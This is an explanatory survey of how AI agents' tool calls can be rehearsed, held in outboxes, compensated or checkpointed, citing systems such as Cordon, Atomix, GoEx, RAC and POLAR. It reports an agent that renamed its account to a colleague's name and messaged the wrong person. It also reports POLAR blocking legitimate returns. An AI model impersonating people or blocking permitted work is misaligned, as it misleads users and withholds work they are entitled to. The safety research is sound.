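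## Can a call be rehearsed or held back before it takes effect?

Railway's 48-hour delay exists only because Railway chose to offer it. Users who want a similar margin for error on other calls have to create it before the requests go out. They can rehearse a call on a stand-in for the live service, or have software hold the real request while the agent keeps working.

### Rehearsing a call

Some APIs offer a dry run, in which the service checks a request without carrying it out, and GoEx has dry runs of its own. How much the service checks varies. Amazon's dry-run option for its rented servers reports only whether the caller has permission, while a fuller dry run might count the records that a deletion would remove. Either way, the live service answers from its own records, but the answer can go out of date within seconds because a dry run reserves nothing. If it shows one hotel room left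 at 90 euros, another guest can take the room before the real request arrives.

A test account is a separate area of a service that holds invented data. Payment companies often provide one in which payments with made-up card numbers succeed or fail as the developer chooses, and no money moves. A developer can use it to check whether a request is well formed and what the agent does after a refusal. Checking whether the agent would charge the right customer is much harder, because the real customers are not in the test account.

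If the provider offers no way to rehearse a call or hold it back, someone else can build a simulated service. For *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of a forum, an online shop and other sites, which they ran on their own machines. An agent can post, buy and delete on these copies without real consequences, but the copies behave only in the ways their builders thought to include.

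Building copies of tools takes work, so Ruan and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools in ToolEmu, their 2023 test framework. The model reads the agent's call and generates a plausible response. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) describes ToolEmu as a set of 144 test cases with 36 toolkits and nine types of risk. In each case, a well-meaning user leaves something important out of the instructions, and an adversarial version of the emulator sets up circumstances in which a wrong guess by the agent does harm. For example, if the user asks the agent to clear old files out of a shared folder, the emulator might simulate a folder where one old file is the only copy of a contract.

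This is a good way to look for risks, and ToolEmu is still in use. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* used it to test whether agents are safer when they can quit a task. But the emulator generates circumstances that make failure likely, so the failure rate does not predict how often an agent would fail in ordinary work. Its invented responses also cannot show what is in the user's own account today.

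An agent can also predict the result of an action before choosing it. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that web and desktop actions are often irreversible, so agents there look ahead instead of rolling back. They cite 2024 work by Gu and colleagues that uses a language model as a "world model" of the internet. Predicting results this way needs no help from the provider. However, if the model has misunderstood who a message is for, it may repeat that mistake when predicting what the message will do.

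The four methods depart from the live service in different places:

| Rehearsal | Permissions | Data | Prices | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | Those of the live credential | Live, but only at that moment | Live, if the option returns them | Their past changes count, but not their next ones |
| Test account | Those of a test credential, often wider | Usually invented | Invented or out of date | Usually none |
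| Simulated service | Whatever the builder programmed | Whatever the builder loaded | Whatever the builder set | Scripted, if there are any |
| Language model as the tool | Guessed | Invented | Invented | Invented |

Rehearsing the post to the team channel would reveal a mistyped channel name, and a dry run would also reveal an expired credential. But the rehearsal would succeed even though the message gives 999 degrees as the highest temperature.

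### Letting the work continue while the output waits

Holding a call back still uses the live service and changes only when the call takes effect. Operating systems researchers found a way to do this while the program keeps running. *Speculative Execution in a Distributed File System* (Nightingale, Chen and Flinn, 2005) starts from a delay common in offices that keep their files on a server. When a program opens a file that has already been copied to the computer, it waits while the computer checks with the server whether the copy is still current.

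Speculator, an addition to Linux, saves a checkpoint of the program and lets it continue as if the copy of the file were current. If the server confirms that it is, Speculator discards the checkpoint. If a colleague has changed the file, Speculator returns the program to the checkpoint, and the program opens the new version. Until the server answers, Speculator keeps the program's output from reaching the screen or the outside network, and it blocks any action that may be impossible to undo, such as restarting the machine.

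Acting on guesses made NFS, a widely used system for shared files, more than 14 times faster in tests with a network delay of 30 milliseconds. It worked because the guesses were usually right (two people seldom change the same file at once) and a checkpoint of a small program took only 52 microseconds. The researchers had also modified the file server to support the technique, and an agent's user cannot modify a payment company's servers.

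A year later, Nightingale, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2006) kept the delayed output but dropped the guessing in *Rethink the Sync*. A program that saves data can wait for the disk, which is slow, or carry on and risk displaying "saved" just before a power cut wipes out the data. Under their method, external synchrony, the program carries on at once, but the operating system holds any output that depends on the unsaved data until the data is on the disk. If the program passes its data to a second program, the second program's output waits too. To the user, the result looks the same as if the program had waited for the disk. In tests with heavy disk use, the method's speed was within 7% of that of the fast, unsafe method.

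Both systems treat changes inside the machine as harmless until somebody outside can observe them. Holding back an agent's calls follows the same reasoning, but the wait can be longer. The operating system only has to confirm that the data is on the disk or that a guess was correct, which usually takes milliseconds. An agent's message may have to wait for the rest of the task, and then a person or a program has to decide whether it is the right message.

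### Cordon's outbox

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a prototype, described in *Cordon*, that makes this decision once for a whole task, which they call a semantic transaction. In their running example, an agent investigating a service failure reads logs that happen to contain a secret access key, summarises them, writes a note on how to fix the fault and notifies the team in a Slack chat channel. Each call looks reasonable by itself, but together they may send the key, or something derived from it, to the channel.

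Cordon sits between the agent and its tools and handles the task as follows:

1. When the agent reads the logs, Cordon gives the result a label and adds it to a record of the task.
2. When the agent writes the note, Cordon puts it in a shadow copy of the workspace, which works much like an ordinary overlay. Cordon also records which earlier results the note came from.
3. When the agent posts to Slack, Cordon sends nothing. It places the message in an outbox, with its destination, its origins and the permission it needs.
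4. Cordon then validates the local changes and waiting messages together. One rule forbids any path from a secret to an unauthorised destination, even if the summary no longer contains the key itself. Another limits a person's approval to one action, one destination and a period of time.
5. If the task passes, Cordon copies the local changes into the real workspace and releases the approved messages. If it fails, Cordon discards the changes and cancels the messages.

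Chen and colleagues write the condition for step 5 as

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*ₜ) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

Here *T* is the task, and *C*ₜ combines the user's intent, the agent's authority and the policy in force at time *t*. *E* stands for the outside effects, and *W* and *D* for the local writes and deletions. A task may commit only if it is valid, its outside effects are still being held back, and its local changes can still be undone. After releasing a message, Cordon can only record what happened and support compensation.

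The researchers tested the Cordon prototype on 45 risky workflows they had written, one for each combination of nine categories of existing defence and five types of risk. In one, a routine-looking helper command altered a sensitive configuration file. In another, a clean-up command stayed inside its permitted folder but deleted far too many files. An agent without protection carried out the harmful effect in all 45. Cordon stopped all 45, while imitations of existing defences, which the researchers also wrote, stopped 14, detected five only after the effect and missed 26.

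The comparison shows that Cordon can catch harm spread over several steps. It is weak evidence of how often Cordon would do so elsewhere, because the same team designed the risks, the rules and the rival defences. A separate test checked whether Cordon interferes with harmless work, using subsets of two standard benchmarks. On one, the agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On the other, it scored 100% both with and without Cordon.

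The paper's headline result on speed needs some care. Cordon cut the average time for the risky workflows by 24.6 to 27.9%, but only if one leaves out the time spent waiting for approval. With the wait included, average time rose from 25.55 to 31.35 seconds when the test policy approved everything, and fell to 23.64 seconds when it rejected risky tasks. Chen and colleagues trace much of the saving to harmful runs that Cordon cut short, which would not help with a harmless task. The figures also imply a wait of only about 12 seconds per workflow in the approve-everything runs, and a person who has to read the logs first would need longer. (Gyawali and colleagues would reduce the interruptions by batching prompts.)

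In 15 trials with failed tasks, Cordon undid local changes in a median of about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could resume every time. A plain Git reset left a median of 73 differences in the files. These results don't apply to a plugin that bypasses Cordon, or to effects that Cordon cannot observe.

### A booking that cannot wait

An outbox suits messages better than bookings. Suppose an agent arranging a trip reserves a hotel room, enters the confirmation number in a form for an airport shuttle, and emails the itinerary to the traveller. The agent can hold the email until everything else has succeeded, because no later step needs a reply to it. But it has to make the reservation before it can fill in the shuttle form, because the confirmation number does not exist until the hotel issues it.

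If the reservation stayed in the outbox, the agent would get only a placeholder in return. Software could hold the shuttle booking too, leaving a blank for the hotel's reservation number and filling it in on release. That would work if the later steps only copied the number. Usually, though, the agent has to read the response before deciding what to do next. The hotel might be full or offer a room for the wrong night, and a plan based on a placeholder would account for neither. Someone else could also take the room while the request was held. The software could not fill the blank with a guess, as Speculator could when it guessed that a file had not changed, because no program can predict the number a hotel will issue.

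So the reservation has to go out early, and the user has to rely on cancelling it if a later step fails. The hotel learns of the booking and may charge a fee.

### Atomix and the gate for irreversible effects

Atomix applies this distinction tool by tool. A developer writes a wrapper of about 17 lines of code for each tool, specifying what the tool may change and how reversible the effect is. Atomix carries out reversible actions at once, including refundable purchases, and undoes them if the task fails. It can delay local changes whose results nothing needs yet. It holds irreversible actions, such as emails and transfers, until they are cleared to run.

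In Mohammadi and colleagues' travel example, the agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car and gets real confirmations. When it tries to send the confirmation email, Atomix returns a notice that the email is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

The gate also takes account of other agents. Atomix gives each piece of work a number that marks its place in the order, and for each resource, such as one customer's booking, it keeps a counter called a frontier. The counter moves up only when all earlier work on that resource has finished. A group of actions *T* with number *e*(*T*) may commit only when

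frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* has read or may change.

If one agent is still cancelling an order, Atomix holds back another agent's email about the order's new delivery address. If the cancellation then changes what the second agent had read, Atomix drops the email and restarts the second agent's work from the new state.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the gate with a mail and web-message receiver that kept everything it got. They interrupted tasks 100 times in each of five ways, such as a failed tool or a timeout, which left 500 emails that should not have been sent. Atomix sent none of them, while all 500 went out with no protection. A system that relied on compensation sent 400, and one that restored a checkpoint and replayed the task sent 200. Every system delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of tasks that should have succeeded, so Atomix was not just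 blocking every email.

Two older methods also let none through, once the researchers had written email handling for them. That handling took 50 and 30 lines of code per tool, so Atomix's advantage on this test is convenience. Atomix's count of zero also includes only effects it had classified before they left. When the researchers deliberately gave the email tool the wrong class, 300 of the 500 emails went out, because the gate never closed. Somebody has to choose the class, so Waghmare and Sufi's trouble with rating tools is a practical problem here.

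The results were closer in a test of recovery from faults. In a simulated shop where 30% of tool calls failed, agents using Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, and agents using checkpoint and replay completed 16. Agents using any other method completed at most two. The researchers compared Atomix with their own versions of all the competing methods, written for the same test program, rather than with finished products.

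A gate cannot make several outside actions succeed or fail together. If a task has two emails waiting, Atomix releases them one after the other, and the second may fail after the first has gone out. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that no software on the user's side can remove this problem unless the services take part in the commit. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about any transaction that runs only on the user's machine.

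Atomix is also demanding to install, because the program that runs the agents has to track the order of their work correctly. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) proposes a simpler gate that holds actions, removes duplicates and blocks outdated ones, without modeling the resources or compensating for completed actions. The paper presents this gate as the cautious choice for actions that may be impossible to undo, such as sending an email or making a payment.

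### When validation approves the wrong effect

Holding an email back gives someone time to check it, but the check may still pass a wrong email. Atomix leaves it to developers to add a rule that checks whether an action makes sense. Cordon comes with rules, though Chen and colleagues do not claim that these establish complete correctness.

If the script in the weather task lacked its filter, Cordon would still release a message giving 999 degrees as the highest temperature of the year, because all of Cordon's conditions would be met. The temperatures come from a public archive, so no secret would reach the channel, and the user has authorised the channel. Before release, the message would still be in the outbox and the local files could still be discarded.

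Chen and colleagues' own argument against defences that check one call at a time also applies to Cordon. A check cannot reliably separate a harmful run from a harmless one if both look identical in the information it receives. With or without the filter, the data passes from the archive through the script to the same channel, so the record of where the message came from looks the same. A developer could add a rule that rejects temperatures above 60 degrees, which would stop the error codes but not a plausible maximum from the wrong year.

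*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded run in which an agent messaged the wrong person. In a simulated company, the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and then waited for 81 turns. The text of the question was intact, and a rule that allowed messages to any colleague would have approved it.

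A validator that reads the whole record of a run might do better. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by groups of agents and found that 72% contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. They suggest using independent judges to read such evidence. However, a language model annotated the runs, and the study doesn't show that a judge would have spotted the evidence in time.

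Even a correct approval can go out of date while a message waits. Atomix checks whether anything the agent read has changed, but it detects only changes made through Atomix. If the hotel uses its own system to move the traveller's booking to another night, the itinerary email still passes the check and goes out with the old date.

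## Can a call be undone after it has taken effect?

If an agent has to book a hotel room before it can continue, its user needs to be able to cancel the booking if something later goes wrong. Database researchers worked out how to organise such cancellations in the 1980s, when they were dealing with transactions that ran for hours and kept shorter ones waiting. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, in which each short transaction commits as soon as it finishes.

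Each short transaction *T*ᵢ has a compensating transaction *C*ᵢ. If every step succeeds, the system runs

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ

If the step after *T*ⱼ fails, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order:

*T*₁, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₁

Other transactions can run between the steps of a saga. This removes the long wait, but other people may see a half-finished saga and act on it.

Compensation also helps when a call succeeds but should not have been made. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, considered transactions that appear correct within the system but turn out to be mistakes for reasons outside it. Ordinary database recovery could not undo these. Many of an agent's mistakes are of this kind. For example, when the agent posts 999 degrees to the team channel, the chat service stores and delivers the message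 without error.

### A trip that fails at the third booking

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel and then cannot get a car. Suppose the traveller starts with €1,000, the flight has a €40 cancellation fee, and the hotel allows free cancellation.

| Step | Call | Result | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
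| *T*₁ | Book the flight | The airline charges €300 | €700 |
| *T*₂ | Book the hotel | The hotel charges €200 | €500 |
| *T*₃ | Book the car | The rental company has no cars left | €500 |
| *C*₂ | Cancel the hotel | The hotel refunds €200 | €700 |
| *C*₁ | Cancel the flight | The airline refunds €260 | €960 |

The saga has worked as intended, but the traveller has no trip and has lost €40. Undoing the steps in reverse order matters when a later step depends on an earlier one. For instance, if the hotel gave a discount to the airline's passengers, cancelling the flight first might lead the hotel to charge the full rate.

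The agent could have avoided the fee by trying to book the car first, since it would then have had nothing to cancel when the car booking was refused. It makes sense to leave the booking with the highest cancellation fee until last, unless it is also the most likely to sell out.

A compensation is itself a call to an outside service, so it can fail too. If the hotel's server is down when the agent tries to cancel, the traveller still has an unwanted booking. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for software developers, recommends designing each compensating step so that repeating it does no further harm, because the program may have to try again. The program also has to save the details it needs, such as the confirmation number, so that they survive a crash.

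The agent may also lack permission to cancel the booking, or the booking may have changed since it was made. If the traveller has phoned the hotel to add a room for a colleague, cancelling the original booking could remove the colleague's room too.

### GoEx and its reversion set

In a saga, someone has to define each compensating transaction. GoEx, a runtime that Patil and colleagues built in 2024, lets a developer or a language model define them for calls to outside services. Its reversion set is a table that matches calls with the calls that reverse them.

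Suppose a user asks GoEx to send a Slack message and then wants to undo it. GoEx looks in the reversion set for a reverse call. If it finds none, it prompts the language model to write one. It then records whether the reversal worked, for future use. Patil and colleagues admit that this guarantees nothing, but they aim to limit the model to one mistake for each kind of call.

If a reverse call deletes the wrong message from the user's real account, the original message remains and another is lost. A reversal that works once may also fail with different arguments. Patil and colleagues note that pairing "send message" with "delete message" is not enough, because the number of messages to delete may be one of the arguments. They let developers decide whether two calls match only when their arguments are the same or whenever they are the same type of call.

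A developer can also fill in the reversion set beforehand and restrict the agent to the calls in it. This is safer, but somebody has to write and maintain a reverse call for everything the agent may do. The developer's guarantee that calls can be undone also depends on the service, which may change its rules.

GoEx can test reversals for databases and folders before relying on them. For a database, the model writes a stripped-down copy, and GoEx runs the action and its reversal on that copy in a container. The user sees the result before deciding. The test can miss problems because the same model writes the action, the reversal and the copy. GoEx can't test the reversal of a call to an outside service this way because it has no copy of the service.

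What GoEx can undo depends on its access. If it has full control of a database, it can hold a transaction open and roll it back, although other users may have to wait. It can do less with an email account. Patil and colleagues suggest saving a local copy of an email before deleting it, which preserves the text, but the mail provider still determines whether the agent can put the message back where it was.

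Where GoEx cannot undo a call, it restricts the agent's permissions to limit the damage, which Patil and colleagues call damage confinement. A user could let an agent read email but not send it. GoEx also searches the user's prompt for the names of services and gives the agent credentials only for those it finds. If the user asked it to send a Slack message, the agent would get credentials for Slack but not for the user's bank account.

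This matching is crude, because a request to email a colleague about a Slack outage would also match Slack. It also doesn't prevent mistakes within the right service. In Patil and colleagues' main example, an assistant should email the user's boss but instead sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. The task requires permission to send email, so GoEx would grant it.

### Is it easier to check the outcome?

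Patil and colleagues claim that results are easier to judge than code, but they do not test this with users, and their paper reports no measurements of GoEx. The claim is plausible when the user can see the whole result. For example, a traveller can spot a wrong date in a hotel confirmation without understanding the program that made the booking.

The idea that a call's result is easier to check than its code is much less plausible when the mistake is something missing. Gyawali and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to delete all log files in a folder, without saying whether to include subfolders or hidden files. If the agent deletes too much, the user sees the tidy folder they expected. In this case, a short script that spells out which files to delete may be easier to check than the result.

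Some results look right even though the process was wrong. If the weather script skipped half the stations, for example, it might still report a believable 41 degrees. The user would have to read the script or repeat part of the analysis to find the error. An agent may also use several other tools before it shows the user anything, and those calls may already have had effects.

Even a clear mistake can be undone only if the user notices it in time. Some mail services let a sender recall an email for only a short period. Patil and colleagues themselves warn that feedback on an agent's actions can arrive late, after other work has built on them. Checking the outcome therefore suits calls that have visible effects and that the service can still reverse when the user checks.

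### Who supplies the compensation, and when

Later designs make different people or programs responsible for compensation. In *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), a language model prepares the compensation while it plans the task. RAC, by Perera and colleagues, finds the compensation after something has failed. POLAR requires a person to describe the possible reversals in advance and checks them before each call.

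| System | Source of the compensation | When the system chooses it | What its developers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoEx | A developer or a language model | When the agent acts or the user asks for an undo | Nothing |
| SagaLLM | A language model | While it plans the task | Whether plans kept to their constraints |
| RAC | A developer, the tool's provider or a language model | After a failure | Success, time and text processed, with simulated tools |
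| POLAR | A person who writes rules for each field | Before the call | Task scores in simulated customer service |

SagaLLM's main example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a budget of $5,000. The model proposes itineraries until the user accepts one. The system then lists five bookings, each with a step that cancels it, and records which bookings depend on which. If the train booking fails, the system can cancel the affected bookings and replan only that part of the trip. Chang and Geng say that a failed saga returns to the original state, but their compensation for a flight is to cancel it "with applicable fees".

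The tests of SagaLLM in March 2025 were mostly about planning. In one, five relatives had to reach a house near Boston for dinner at six, and one relative's flight was delayed by three hours. Claude 3.7, a language model, produced a new plan that left the oven unattended and moved dinner to half past six. In such a case, SagaLLM saves everyone's position and constraints outside the model, returns to the last saved state and makes a new schedule. This is useful for planning, but cancelling an entry in a schedule is much easier than cancelling a paid booking with an airline.

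RAC adds a layer between the agent and its tools that works as follows:

1. It writes each tool call to a permanent log, along with the result.
2. If a call fails, it tries again when the fault looks temporary. Otherwise it asks a language model to find an alternative tool.
3. If neither works, it goes back through the log and runs the compensation for each completed call, in reverse order. For a flight, it takes the confirmation number from the airline's logged response and passes it to the cancellation tool.
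4. It tells the agent what it has undone, so that the agent can decide what to do next.

A developer can specify each tool's compensation, the call meant to undo its effect, or the tool's provider can include it in the MCP description that agents already read. If neither does, RAC uses a language model to choose one. The model can pick the wrong cancellation tool, but it can't get the order wrong, because ordinary code runs the compensations in reverse order.

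RAC undoes all the completed calls, even if the user would rather keep the flight and take a taxi. In the published pseudocode, it stops and reports an error as soon as one compensation fails. In the trip example, if the hotel cancellation failed, the flight would stay booked too.

The most worrying choice is that when RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it assumes the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues explain that there is no way to "unprint" a document, and that raising an error for every such tool would interfere with normal work. But this assumption puts sending an email in the same category as running a search. Waghmare and Sufi instead class an unknown tool as irreversible until someone has rated it.

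#### What the RAC tests found

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with an ordinary agent, the same agent with recovery instructions in its prompt, and SagaLLM. They could not get the published SagaLLM code to run and its developers did not reply, so the SagaLLM results come from a version that Perera's team repaired.

The most relevant tests involved faults that the task description had not mentioned. In two of them, agents scheduled jobs on machines that broke down, either temporarily or for good. In the third, an agent had to book flights for three people, and the test made the last booking fail, so the agent had to cancel the other two. Each method had three attempts at each task, using the model Gemini 2.5 Flash:

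| Method | Temporary breakdown | Permanent breakdown | Third flight booking fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Agent with recovery instructions | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Modified SagaLLM | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| RAC | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

These results favour RAC, but each task was attempted only three times. When the researchers repeated the tests with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, the ordinary agent also handled the permanent breakdown in all three attempts. No method, including RAC, ever completed the flight task. On another task, the paper's tables are inconsistent about whether RAC with the weaker model succeeded three times or once.

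The flight results also show 15 compensations for RAC, although cancelling two bookings should take only two. The agent may have retried the bookings after each rollback. In a simulation this only wastes time, but at €40 per cancellation, 15 would cost €600. When the researchers removed the modified SagaLLM's limits in the permanent-breakdown test, it made a new plan ten times and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up.

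When a task description mentioned the possible faults, RAC's advantage over an ordinary agent mostly disappeared. On five such planning tasks, the ordinary agent succeeded every time and usually processed less text. RAC did better in simulated customer service for an airline, where it succeeded in 97% of cases and the ordinary agent in 82%. But these rates count correctly handing the customer to a person as a success, so they do not show how well either agent reverses a mistake.

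*UndoBench* is designed to test an agent's ability to do a task separately from its ability to recover when a service fails partway through. It has 36 workflows in eight areas of business and 36 faults. Such a test would be a better basis for comparing RAC with its rivals.

Perera and colleagues' results also do not clearly show whether a developer or a model should supply the compensation. They tried both on seven tasks, and the developer's choices made no clear difference to success. But when the model chose, RAC recorded compensations in only one of the seven. They did not report the comparison for the flight task, where choosing the right cancellation mattered most.

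RAC starts a rollback when a tool reports an error or when a check written by the developer finds a problem. It would not start one for the wrong temperatures in the team channel unless the developer had written a check for them.

#### Looking for an undo before acting

POLAR, the system that scores each possible remedy between 0 and 1, avoids the search for a compensation after a failure by doing it beforehand. When the agent proposes one or more calls, POLAR works backwards through them and looks for a rule that reverses each. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

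φ(π) = min φ(*u*), taken over every step *u* in the reverse sequence π

If cancelling a hotel scores 0.99 and cancelling a flight scores 0.85, the trip scores 0.85. This is above POLAR's threshold of 0.80, so the agent may proceed. Adding an email to the travel company, which scores 0, lowers the score of the whole sequence to 0, and POLAR blocks it. POLAR never carries out the reverse sequence, so a high score only means that someone has written down how to undo the calls.

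*POLAR* reports tests with six language models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Agents using POLAR had higher average task scores than unprotected agents in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models did better at the airline, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the shop, the score of one of the stronger models fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges there because its rules treated them as irreversible effects on the outside world, even though customers who ask for a return usually want that effect.

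A further test casts doubt on whether the search for a reversal explains any of the gains. With a restricted set of rules, POLAR found no way to undo any change at the airline, so it blocked nearly every call that would have changed a booking. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full set of rules in a separate run. A weak agent may do better just because it makes fewer changes. The task scores also do not measure how many harmful calls POLAR prevented.

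STRATUS, a 2026 system for repairing faults in cloud computing, works in an easier setting because the operator usually controls the machines it repairs. According to *POLAR*, it saves a checkpoint before each limited set of repairs, and a separate "Undo Agent" keeps a list of the actions taken. STRATUS then keeps or reverses the repairs based on a score for the fault's severity, so it can undo repairs that ran without an error but made things worse. An agent that books travel has no comparable score for the state of the trip and no checkpoint of the airline's database.

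### What service providers could add

All these systems run outside the service and have to work out how to reverse a call to it. The service's developers know which records a call changes and how long the changes can be undone, so Gyawali and colleagues propose that services offer an undo stub alongside each call. A stub is the piece of code through which a program calls a function on another machine, and the undo stub would call a reversal routine written by those developers.

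The undo routine would vary by service. One service might allow an undo only for a limited time. A cloud company might shut down a server that an agent had rented by mistake but keep the payment. Other services might not offer an undo at all, which would be useful to know before making the call.

Each response would also include an undo context, with any limits on the undo and the information needed to request it. The agent would learn more from this than from RAC's MCP description, which names a compensating tool but gives no deadline. The undo context could also reflect the terms of a particular booking.

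An undo context is especially useful when one service relies on others. Suppose an agent asks a travel site for a hotel and a car. At 10:00 the site books the hotel, which allows an undo for 24 hours. At 10:02 it books the car, which allows 30 minutes. The two deadlines are 10:00 tomorrow and 10:32 today. The site combines them by taking the earlier one:

deadline for the package = min(10:00 tomorrow, 10:32 today) = 10:32 today

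If the travel site has its own deadline, the comparison includes that too. The response reaches the agent at 10:03, which leaves 29 minutes to reverse the whole package. A user who checks the booking at 11:00 is too late to reverse the package, even though the hotel would still cancel its part. The site would do better to return the two separate deadlines as well as the combined one, so that the agent can still cancel just the hotel.

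An undo can fail even if the user requests it before the deadline. If the user asks at 10:31 and the car company's server does not respond for two minutes, the request may arrive too late, and the site might already have cancelled the hotel by then. The site should therefore cancel the car first, because it has the earlier deadline. In this example, that is also the reverse of the booking order. If the site had booked the car first, the usual order of a saga would leave the most urgent cancellation until last.

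Services would also need to identify which calls belong together. Patil and colleagues suggest that an agent send a session or transaction identifier with each request, so that the service could find the related actions and possibly roll them back. An undo routine would still have to check for later changes by other people, but a service can do this more reliably than an agent because it has the current records.

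Neither proposal comes with a working implementation, but a much older research system showed that services can cooperate on repairs. *Asynchronous Intrusion Recovery for Interconnected Web Services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) describes Aire, which repairs the effects of an attack that has spread from one web service to others. An attacker who gets into one service may use its connections to change data elsewhere, much as a mistaken agent might. Aire is designed to pass repairs between services even when some are temporarily unavailable.

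In experiments, Aire recovered from four realistic attacks, including one based on a flaw in Facebook's login system. On Askbot, an existing web application, it used 19 to 30% more processor time and stored 6 to 9 kilobytes for each request. A million requests would therefore need 6 to 9 gigabytes, which many services could store. The researchers also found that existing applications took little effort to adapt. However, each service's operator has to make the changes, so an agent's user cannot add this kind of repair to a chat service or an airline that has not adopted it.

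## What goes wrong when an agent is rewound and calls again?

Aire works only if every service takes part in the repair. Many agent frameworks, the software that runs an agent's loop, offer a simpler recovery that needs no help from the services. They save checkpoints of the agent and restore one when something goes wrong.

The attraction is easy to see. A long task can take hours and a great many paid calls to a model, so after a crash the user would rather continue from a recent checkpoint than start again. An operator can also go back to try a different approach, or to correct one of the agent's decisions. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems that offer checkpoints and described five in detail:

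| System | What a checkpoint holds | When the system saves one |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results and pending steps | After each step |
| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs and the agents' memory | After each completed task, by default |
| Hermes | The project's files | Before the agent changes a file, once the user has turned checkpoints on |
| Cline | The project's files, linked to a point in the task's history | After file changes and terminal commands |
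| E2B | The files and memory of a whole sandbox, including its running programs | When the developer's program asks for one |

Even E2B's checkpoint, the broadest of the five, covers only the sandbox, so restoring it doesn't delete a message the agent posted in the team channel after the checkpoint. The restored agent has no record of the message and will probably post it again.

Restoring the agent also often fails to fix the agent's own mistakes. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

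### Saving before or after the call

When LangGraph resumes from a checkpoint, it reruns every later step, including any tool calls. It saves a checkpoint only when a whole step has finished. Suppose one step pays an invoice and then fetches the receipt. If the fetch fails and the step crashes, the latest checkpoint is from before the payment, so the resumed agent pays again.

AgentRewind, by Zhuang and colleagues, handles the steps before a checkpoint more carefully. It returns the logged result of each earlier tool call instead of sending the call again. But everything after the checkpoint runs live, so a payment made between the checkpoint and the crash could still be repeated.

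Changing the order of paying and saving doesn't solve this. If the agent pays first and crashes before it can save, the checkpoint shows an unpaid invoice and the agent pays twice. If it saves "paid" first and crashes before paying, the checkpoint shows a paid invoice and nobody ever pays it.

Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources. They caused a failure between the two operations and then resumed from the latest checkpoint. Acting before saving went wrong in 90 workflows, and saving before acting went wrong in 93. These high rates are unsurprising because every failure was timed to fall between the two operations. They show that neither order protects against a crash at that point, but give little indication of how often one will happen. Only 40 of the team's 1,735 runs of ordinary benchmark tasks left an effect outside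 the checkpoint that the restored agent had lost track of. But few of those tasks had lasting effects on outside services, so an agent that pays invoices all day would presumably have this problem more often.

A more cautious design, described in *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), records the planned request before sending it and records the outcome when there is one. If the system crashes in between, it marks the call as unknown and does not send it again. It may request a receipt from the service, if the service can provide one. This prevents the double payment, but someone still has to find out whether the first payment went through.

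### How an idempotency key prevents a second payment

Services have a well-established way to make repeated requests safe. An idempotency key is an identifier that the caller sends with a request so that the service can recognise a repeat. For a payment it works as follows:

1. The caller creates a key, usually a long random string, and sends it with the request to pay.
2. The bank makes the payment and stores the key with its response.
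3. The connection drops, and the caller never gets the response.
4. The caller sends the same request with the same key. The bank finds the key and returns the stored response without paying again.

If the first request never reached the bank, the bank won't find the key at step 4 and will make the payment then. Either way, the payee gets the money exactly once. Engineers call this exactly-once execution. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that a caller achieves it by repeating the request with the same key until an answer arrives, as long as the service acts on each key at most once.

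A service may delete an idempotency key, which marks a retry as a repeat, after a time, and it then treats a late retry as a new request. The retry must also be identical to the original. Stripe, a payment company, returns an error if a request reuses a key with different payment details. An ordinary program can store the request and resend the copy, but a language model that has gone back to a checkpoint writes the request again and may change the details.

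### The $500 transfer that became $1,000

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The agent generates a random reference number, which the bank uses to detect duplicates, and the transfer succeeds. The agent then asks another service to confirm the receipt, but a malformed reply crashes the agent.

The framework restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The old reference number is gone from the agent's context, so the agent makes up a new one. The bank finds no earlier payment with that number and pays again. Bob now has $1,000, and the bank's records show two ordinary transfers with different references.

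Zheng and colleagues point out that even with the deliberate randomness in the model's output turned off, tiny rounding differences in the hardware can lead the model to write something different the second time.

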